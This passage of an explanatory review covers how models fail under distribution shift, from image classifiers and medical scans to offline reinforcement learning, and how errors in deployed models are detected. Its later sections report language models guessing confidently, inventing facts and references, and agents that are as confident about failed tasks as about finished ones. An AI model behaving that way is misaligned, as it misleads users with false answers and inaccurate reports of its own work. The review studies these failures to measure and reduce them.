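| Dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 2.1 points | 25.1 points |
| Full ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.7 points | 20.6 points |

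The full ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks. BatchEnsemble uses less compute and memory because its members share most of their weights. The dropout method averages several predictions from one network, randomly switching off different units for each one.

The single network's probabilities were more evenly spread on degraded images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but its calibration error rose almost tenfold. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 56%, while its average confidence fell from 97.5% to about 88%, assuming it was overconfident throughout. The full ensemble reduced the calibration error on degraded images by about a third, which still left it at six times the single network's error on ordinary images.

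### Recent measurements of calibration under shift

Overconfidence under distribution shift is an old finding. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues showed that temperature scaling often fails even under moderate shift. More recent experiments cover newer networks and more realistic shifts.

For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts, including new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and photographs from other places. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than their members, with every calibration method tested. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were also better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining ensembles with foundation models gave the best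 results.

For a single model, adding unrelated photographs of textures when fitting the temperature, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, improved calibration under shift, even for medical scans. The texture images often made ensembles worse, however. The methods that helped most under shift also often made calibration worse on ordinary images, so a developer who doesn't know how far the deployment distribution will differ from the training distribution can't choose the best setting in advance.

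In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues found less benefit from ensembles. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding, on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They trained only a final classification layer on top of each encoder, then degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

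Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. All but one of the encoders had a calibration error above 20 points at the middle level, and at the highest level the errors ranged from 32 to 82 points. Almost all were overconfident. Low accuracy is unavoidable under complete cloud cover, since the ground may not be visible, but a well-calibrated model would have low confidence in its predictions there.

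Temperature scaling and ensembles could not make up for this loss of calibration. Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The ensembles in this experiment consisted of five final layers on the same encoder, which may explain why they helped less than those in the other two studies. If the encoder gives a clouded forest the embedding of a lake, all five members receive the same misleading embedding.

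The encoders trained on satellite or aerial images did worse in this respect than those trained on everyday photographs. Their embeddings changed less when the image deteriorated, and their confidence hardly fell. About 14% of their predictions met three conditions: the prediction was wrong, its confidence was above 90%, and the image's embedding had moved more than the median. The share was about 6% for the encoders trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite and aerial encoders' training rewards features that stay the same when an image is disturbed. This evidence is only correlational, but it points to a limit on the drift that Kang and colleagues described. If an encoder produces nearly the same embedding for a degraded image, the signal doesn't shrink enough to lower the confidence.

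*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that classifiers are overconfident. It compared three newer ImageNet classifiers with three older ones on 97 shifted test sets. The newer classifiers were underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 3.8 points. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the newer models' calibration errors fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points and the older models' errors rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

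In both groups, shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. The newer models became better calibrated because this cancelled their initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand can therefore make calibration under shift worse. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 9.4 points to 1.6, but for EVA, another of the newer models, it increased the error on the most degraded images by 3.4 points.

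Some current measurements show much worse calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on sketches, one of the shifts on which Kang and colleagues saw outputs move towards the constant guess. It reports calibration errors above 55 points without correction, and often below 15 with the recalibration method it proposes. The size of the problem thus varies greatly with the network and the shift, so a single figure for "calibration under shift" would mean little.

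### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter in use. Their 50 copies of one ImageNet classifier, for example, had nearly equal test scores but differed on pixelated photographs. They found the same problem in medical imaging, language processing, predictions from health records and genomics.

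Noise in the data makes such models even harder to tell apart. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880. Between −π and π, they differ by at most about 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and almost 800 at 3π. If the measurements are noisy enough, no test on data between −π and π can show which function produced them. More data would help if the noise were small.

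In the satellite experiment, calibration on clean images was little help in choosing a model for cloudy ones. On clean images, encoders trained on satellite data and encoders trained on everyday photographs had almost the same average accuracy (84.7% and 83.9%) and calibration error (3.4 and 3.8 points). Lehmann and colleagues then ranked all 16 encoders by calibration on clean images and again under medium cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An encoder that was better calibrated than another on clean images was also better calibrated under cloud only about 54% of the time. For accuracy, the figure was about 70%. These estimates are imprecise with only 16 encoders, but the agreement between rankings also declined as noise and blur became more severe.

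These encoders differed in design and training data, whereas the 50 copies of the ImageNet classifier differed only in their random seeds. In both cases, the ordinary test score gives the buyer or developer little reason to prefer one candidate. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use, but such a test only helps with the shift it contains. For example, the encoder that was best calibrated under cloud ranked in the middle under motion blur.

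### Silent failures in medical images

A hospital could send a classifier's least confident answers to a doctor and accept the rest. This works only if the errors are among the least confident answers, which calibration doesn't guarantee. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, about 50 will be wrong, and they will have the same confidence as the correct ones.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine ways of scoring confidence on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. They created three kinds of shift between the training and test data: they degraded the images, used images from a clinic or laboratory batch absent from the training data, or left certain forms of a disease out of training.

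One measure averages a model's error rate as its least confident answers are removed one by one. Suppose a model gets one of four answers wrong. If that answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 25% for all four answers and 0% for the most confident three, two and one, which average to about 6%. If it has the highest confidence, the rates are 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, which average to about 52%. The measure therefore depends both on how often the model is wrong and on whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

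The results below use the simplest score, the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class. Lower values are better.

| Images | No shift | Degraded images | New clinic or batch | New form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | Not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cells | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | Not tested | 12.1% |

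The skin lesion classifier was excellent on familiar lesions, even when the clinic changed. Its result was about ninety times worse on two types of lesion absent from its training data. The best of the nine scores still gave 45.5% in that test.

None of the more elaborate scores consistently beat the simple one, although averaging the simple score over several predictions made with dropout gave the best results overall. A score could be the best for skin images from one hospital and poor for those from another. Bungert and colleagues concluded that these systems were not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

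They then looked at the images behind the most confident errors. One hospital's malignant skin lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and so resembled benign ones. Some benign lesions of an unfamiliar type had the rough skin and irregular shape of the malignant lesions in the training data. Brightening a CT scan reduced the contrast around a malignant nodule, which made it look benign. What the classifiers had learned from the training images led them to confident wrong answers. Such errors are systematic, since other lesions with the same appearance would probably get the same wrong diagnosis.

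### What a confidence score leaves out

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give a geometric reason why some errors don't show up in a network's confidence. In one of their networks, the last layer before the class scores describes each image with 768 numbers, from which the network's confidence is calculated as a single number. For small changes to the 768 numbers around any image, confidence changes fastest in one direction and hardly changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it. Two images can therefore differ considerably in these numbers but receive the same confidence.

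Their detector, CANARY, uses some of this unused information. It removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, because these mainly separate the classes and the confidence already reflects them. It then measures how far the remaining features of a new image are from those of training images in the predicted class. An image that the network labels "dog" with high confidence is suspect if its remaining features are unlike those of the training images of dogs. CANARY combines this distance with the ordinary confidence, using a weight chosen on unshifted images.

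Shin and Kim tested it on five ImageNet networks with 77 shifts each. By their main measure, CANARY identified errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 combinations, and the three exceptions were within random variation. The gains were small, though. For a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, confidence alone ranked the correct answer higher 83.2% of the time in the network with the largest gain on this list, and CANARY did so 84.1% of the time:

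| Network | Confidence alone | CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.2% | 84.1% |

On ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult natural photographs, the figure for ResNet-50, an older network, was 55.4% with confidence alone and 55.6% with CANARY, compared with 50% for guessing.

CANARY cannot detect an unfamiliar image whose features are typical of the wrong class, the same problem that caused most of the failures Pearce and colleagues measured. Detecting such a case requires information beyond the features, such as the original image, a second examination or the eventual outcome. Monitoring a whole stream of cases can sometimes reveal that the population has changed, but not necessarily which answer is wrong.

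### Researchers choose the shifts

All these experiments depend on labels for the unfamiliar cases. Researchers often degrade images artificially, partly because a blurred photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog". Of the 77 shifts in the CANARY experiment, 75 were artificial, so its averages mostly reflect blur, noise, simulated weather and similar changes. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results on artificial shifts do not always hold for natural ones, so they used shifts between hospitals, scanners and locations.

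Researchers also select natural images in ways that affect the results. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. A high error rate on this set shows that such photographs exist, but not how common they are. The skin lesion experiment has the same limitation, because the researchers chose which lesion types to leave out of training. A clinic that rarely sees those types would have far fewer errors than the test suggests, while one that often sees them might have as many.

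A benchmark gives an error rate for a particular shift in the inputs, and a developer would need to know how often that shift occurs to estimate the error rate in use. Benchmarks cannot test changes that nobody thought to include. They also cannot measure how long errors would go unnoticed in use, because the researchers have the correct answers from the start.

### Overrated actions in offline reinforcement learning

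A reinforcement learning system learns to estimate the value of each action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it, and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from a fixed log of past actions and their results. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) uses "extrapolation error" in a narrower sense, for errors in estimating the value of an action in a situation where the log has no example of it.

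These errors do more harm than ordinary prediction errors because the system uses its estimates to choose actions. Suppose the log for an industrial furnace contains only one setting, which the system correctly values at 10. Several settings missing from the log are each worth 8, but the system's estimate for each is equally likely to be 4 points too high or 4 points too low, independently of the others. The estimates are correct on average, yet the system will choose a missing setting whenever it values at least one of them at 12.

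| Settings missing from the log | Chance of choosing one of them | Average value expected | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 94% | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 12.0 | 8.0 |

With four missing settings, the system picks one that it estimates at almost 12 but that yields about 8, less than the 10 it would have got by keeping the logged setting. More options make the result worse, because there are more chances that one estimate is too high. A system that could try the settings would soon measure the yield of 8 and lower its estimate, but a fixed log doesn't provide that correction during training.

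The error can also spread to actions that are in the log. Many systems calculate an action's value as its immediate reward plus a discount factor γ times the highest estimated value in the next situation. If choosing the highest estimate adds an overestimate of δ at every step, the error e in the estimated values satisfies e = γ(e + δ), so e = γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the error is 9 times δ, and with γ = 0.99 it is 99 times δ.

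Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They trained two systems with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot and so produced the data. The other performed much worse. Its preferred actions differed from those in the data, and it could not try them to find out what they led to. The researchers then restricted the system to actions similar to those in the data. This reduces the error, but it can also rule out a better action that nobody has tried.

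The drift towards a constant offers some protection, depending on the training data. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for choosing any given class was −3.5, because nine of the ten classes were wrong for each image. As the images became noisier, the predicted rewards moved towards this average and the system abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. But if the training data had contained only correct choices, the average reward for every class would have been +1, and the same drift would have led the system to choose a class instead of abstaining.

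## Experiments on language models given unfamiliar questions and tasks

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining fits the network to a vast collection of text, and post-training adapts it to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers rarely know which questions and tasks are new to a language model, whereas they can be sure that scans from a particular hospital are new to an image classifier if they leave them out of its training.

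### Questions that are probably unfamiliar

The developers of leading models disclose little about their training text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this limits their theory, because outsiders can't measure how far a question is from text they can't see. Even with access to the text, similar wording would be a poor sign that the training data settle the answer, because changing one word of a riddle can change its answer, and two passages can state the same fact in entirely different words.

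Researchers therefore look for questions that are likely to be unfamiliar for some other reason. Many tests ask for rare facts. Others ask about events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, or about facts that change. *Know2Guess* (2026) gives FreshQA as an example of a test that uses changing facts. A wrong answer to these questions may simply be out of date. Some tests alter a well-known puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong, then check whether the model still gives that answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that some models may make a mistake when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, if that wording is rare in their training text.

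Researchers can also train a small model from scratch. This gives up realism, but they then know everything the model has seen.

### A model trained only on letter puzzles

Zhao and colleagues used this last approach to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their training data contained only strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The other moves the first letter to the end. Each problem gave a string and two operations to apply in turn, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

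| Operations in the test | Outputs correct in full |
|---|---|
| Pairs seen in training | 100% |
| A new pair, with both operations seen in other pairs | 0.01% |
| A new pair, with one unseen operation | 0% |
| Only unseen operations | 0% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the model had been trained on both operations. In that test, its intermediate strings were all correct, but almost all its answers were wrong. In another test, the researchers asked a model to replace the letters of HUSP twice, which gives UHFC and then HUSP again. The model wrote UHFC, but then it moved the first letter to the end, which was the last step in all its training examples, and answered HFCU.

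The opposite mismatch occurred when the researchers reversed the order of two operations. Every answer was right, but every intermediate string was wrong. The order of these operations doesn't affect the result, so a model that repeated its trained sequence still reached the right answer. With a third operation, for which order does matter, both the steps and the answers were wrong every time.

A change in length had a similar effect. A model trained on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter strings right. Given IGLLQ, it answered TYYV instead of the correct TYYDV.

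Like the training examples, the wrong outputs had a plausible intermediate string followed by an answer. Zhao and colleagues call such output "fluent nonsense", although fluency here only means well-formed strings of letters. Their main measure counts an output as wrong if even one letter is wrong. On new pairs of familiar operations, the average edit distance from the correct output was only 0.13, where 0 means identical. The models also learned an unseen pair quickly when about 0.015% of the examples in a further round of training were of the new kind.

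### Whether small models represent large ones

One objection is that a model trained only on letter strings has had no chance to learn what "apply this operation twice" means in general, whereas a leading model has learned from far more varied text. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch were also small, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

A revised version of the paper repeated the tests on two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Both were first trained on the letter puzzles until they solved the familiar kinds perfectly. On new pairs of familiar operations, LLaMA got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. Neither solved problems with an unseen operation. After training on two-step problems, both got 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.3% on three-step problems.

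Size and ordinary pretraining were therefore not enough to prevent the failure. But both models gave random answers before this training, so they learned what the operations' labels meant only from thousands of examples with the same few patterns. A larger model can thus become as rigid as a small one after narrow training. The test did not cover broad training, and both models are much smaller than the leading ones.

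The theory accompanying the experiments does not settle the question either. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error rate on new data is at most the training error, plus twice the distance between the training and new data distributions, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the distributions do not overlap, as with an entirely new pair of operations. The limit is then above 200%, so it does not rule out any error rate.

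Written reasoning can also correct an error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Spelling the word out helps because models receive it as a few tokens, not as separate letters.

### Facts that follow no pattern

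A model can learn a rule of grammar from one set of sentences and apply it to others because the rule recurs throughout the training text, but it cannot work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays. If the training text doesn't give the birthday, the data hardly constrain the answer, and a model that names a date is extrapolating even though the question is ordinary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

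Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. They show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. If facts follow no pattern, no classifier can tell which unseen statements are true, so the model must also make errors when writing.

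To estimate how many, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training collection concern someone whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern someone whose birthday hasn't appeared at all. For those people, a guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

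error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's answers match the training text. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound gives:

| Training examples | Subtracted for sample size | Minimum error rate |
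|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The bound assumes that the training text is free of errors, that every question has one correct answer unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that the test questions come from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the text contains mistakes or the questions come from elsewhere. An earlier version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough, without an added assumption about the facts' probabilities.

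δ is small if the model produces relatively probable answers about as often as the training text contains them. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, though it doesn't concern any confidence that the model states. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large if the training text usually gives an answer. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models, and post-training can in principle avoid it by teaching a model to abstain.

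The bound also doesn't explain every hallucination. Most publications appear several times in training text, so few should count as facts seen once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Models can learn to abstain, but they still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave a little.

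Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it abstains on those, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it scores 64% on average and gives about 360 wrong answers. A large enough penalty for errors reverses the ranking. If each wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

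In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affected four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from their reported scores with and without a penalty of 1.

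| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with comparison | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The comparison cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

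Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question so that a model can adjust to it. The four models abstained more often as the stated penalty for an error rose, but they were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would favour the wrong method. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models results from developers pursuing such scores. Developers compete on many of the same tests, but their models now differ greatly in how often they abstain.

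### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience*, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures accuracy and guessing separately. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gives 10 wrong answers and abstains on 30 has a hallucination rate of 25%.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, leading models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which replaced the first version in October 2026. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly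 comparable, but this change is far too small to explain a fall from 88% to 4% within a year.

The most accurate model on the new version, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstains or answers only partly on about 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right.

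Newer models do not always guess less. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A low hallucination rate also does not mean that a model knows a lot. On a later leaderboard for the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

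Other tests from the second half of 2026 show the same wide variation. *Jais 3* (2026), a developer's report on its own Arabic and English models, says that all six mostly abstained on SimpleQA questions they could not answer correctly. Two of the three leading models in the comparison guessed on almost every such question.

A model is most useful if it abstains on the questions it would get wrong and answers the rest. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested whether models do this, using multiple-choice questions on Arctic science that included an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, the eight models' abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so that every choice except abstaining was an error. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average,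 and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. In this test, abstention rates depended far more on the model than on whether the correct answer was available.

*PhantomBench* (2026) asked six smaller open models about invented concepts. The models gave a false account in 33% of cases when asked what a concept meant, but wrongly accepted the concept in only 16% when asked whether it existed. Questions that assumed the concept existed thus led to errors that a direct question would have avoided. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

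Greater ability alone does not seem to solve the problem. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models questions whose answers depended on chance, so nobody could know them. The share of questions on which a model committed to an answer ranged from 0% to 100% across models and did not track their general ability.

### Why errors in prose are hard to see

A paragraph has no range of valid values to check it against, as a number sometimes does. A negative river level is impossible, so a forecast of one must be wrong, and an instrument can flag a blood pressure outside a set range.

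The argument about patterns suggests another reason these errors go unnoticed. Spelling, grammar and the usual form of a reference follow patterns that a model learns well, while a particular name or date may follow none. Errors therefore tend to occur in details that a reader can check only by looking them up, and the rest of the sentence is as polished as usual. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, all three gave wrong answers. One answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and another named a closed-end fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Someone who saw the answers side by side would become suspicious, but a user normally sees only one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases they had believed to be real.

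Zhao and colleagues warn that a plausible but flawed chain of reasoning may deceive people more than a plainly wrong answer, because it looks like evidence. This concern is reasonable, but their experiments did not test it because they did not include readers. Prose can also be easier to check than a single number, since it often contains names and references that a reader can look up.

### Agents that rate their own work

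An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Its user may see only a closing message that the task is done. That message is useful only if the agent's confidence is lower when it has failed than when it has succeeded.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA test and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

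Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, and the Claude models did especially well. A well-calibrated agent can still be as confident about its failures as about its successes, so Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure. Recent models generally did better on this measure in the airline tasks, but they showed no noticeable improvement on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

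This measure shows whether confidence separates finished tasks from failed ones, not how often agents report success after failing. Its results also depend on correct grading. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents were better calibrated on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly and says so counts as an overconfident failure.

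Checking an agent once is not enough either. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. In the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. If an agent refunds the wrong amount, its message that it issued a refund is still accurate, so someone will notice the error only by recalculating the amount.

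## Detecting errors when the correct answers are late or missing

Someone can catch an agent's wrong refund by recalculating the amount, but most predictions can't be checked this way because the correct answer is an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a borrower defaulting, a patient returning to hospital or a customer cancelling. Finding the model's errors then depends on labels. These may fail to expose an error because they arrive late, because they exist only for some cases, or because people acted on the model's output and changed the outcome.

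### Late labels

A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). A loan may default months after the lending decision. Solozobov calls this wait the blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), and reports that payment companies commonly observe a fraud model for 120 days or more to evaluate it.

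Anyone who relies on outcomes to detect a model's errors can't detect them until the labels arrive. If labels take four months and a model starts to miss 50 frauds a month, it will have missed about 200 before the first of them shows up in the labels.

### Labels that exist only for some cases

Late labels eventually arrive, but when labels are selective, some cases never get one. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) also gives the example of an employer that sees job performance only for the people it hires. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in research on medical testing, child welfare, policing, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

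Suppose 100 people from a group missing from a lender's training data apply for loans. All of them would repay, but the model rejects 80.

| Model's decision | Applicants | Would repay | Repayments the lender sees | Recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Reject | 80 | 80 | None | 0 |

The model is wrong about 80% of the group, but its recorded error is zero. The 20 repaid loans look like evidence that it works well. Wrong approvals show up as defaults, so a lender who corrects the model only in response to recorded errors will tend to make it stricter. Retraining does not solve the problem, because the new data will include only the 20 approved applicants.

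According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the models' accuracy for all applicants.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. If the lender rejects every applicant of a certain kind, there is nobody of that kind to give more weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs two assumptions to obtain a single estimate of performance. Every kind of case must have some chance of receiving a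 label, and among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to its outcome. The second assumption fails if, for example, a judge releases defendants who make a good impression in court but the data don't record that impression.

The lender could instead approve a few rejected applicants at random. If the model were right to reject this group, perhaps a third of them would repay. The chance that five out of five would repay is then (1/3)^5, or 0.4%, so five repaid loans would be strong evidence against the model. When the model is right, however, the lender loses money on some extra defaults. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree, but this can't expose an error that the experts share.

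### Outcomes that change because of the prediction

Labels can be misleading even when they arrive for every case. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes selective labels from intervention effects, where a decision influences the outcome and nobody sees what would have happened after a different decision.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses the example of a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the model schedule an early follow-up appointment for high-risk patients. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, all of them get a follow-up, and 20 return. The hospital can't tell from its data whether the model was right and the follow-up halved the risk, or the true risk was 20% all along and the follow-up made no difference.

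In the first case, a good model looks badly calibrated because its use helped prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that the more a model improves outcomes, the larger this bias becomes. One remedy is to withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients and check its predictions on them. This gives an accurate estimate of calibration, but it may put those patients at risk once clinicians depend on the model.

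Leaving out the treated patients does not solve the problem, because untreated patients disproportionately have a low predicted risk, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. They also explain that ignoring the effects of treatment can produce too many false alarms, and they use simulations to study how too much trust in a model may delay the discovery that it has got worse. If clinicians treat every patient the model flags, no untreated high-risk patients remain to check it on.

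The opposite distortion makes a harmful model look accurate. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a certain group of patients will die whatever doctors do. If doctors then stop treating these patients and they die, the predictions turn out to be correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models like this, which still perform well on measured metrics after deployment even though their use makes patients worse off. It also shows that when a model becomes less able to tell high-risk from low-risk patients, this can be a sign that its use is helping them. A monitor that tracks only accuracy would then flag the helpful model and miss the harmful one.

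An experiment can test whether a task has this problem. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the probability of an outcome as p*(x, ŷ), a function of the person's features x and the prediction ŷ, and proposes intervention tests to detect the dependence on ŷ.

### Identical data, different accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the shift, a model's accuracy on new data cannot be estimated from the new inputs and the model's outputs alone. For an arbitrary classifier, accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions, the labelled training distribution and the new inputs together allow just one relation between the new inputs and the correct answers. This is true even when the training distribution and the distribution of new inputs are known perfectly, so collecting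 more unlabelled data does not remove the need for assumptions.

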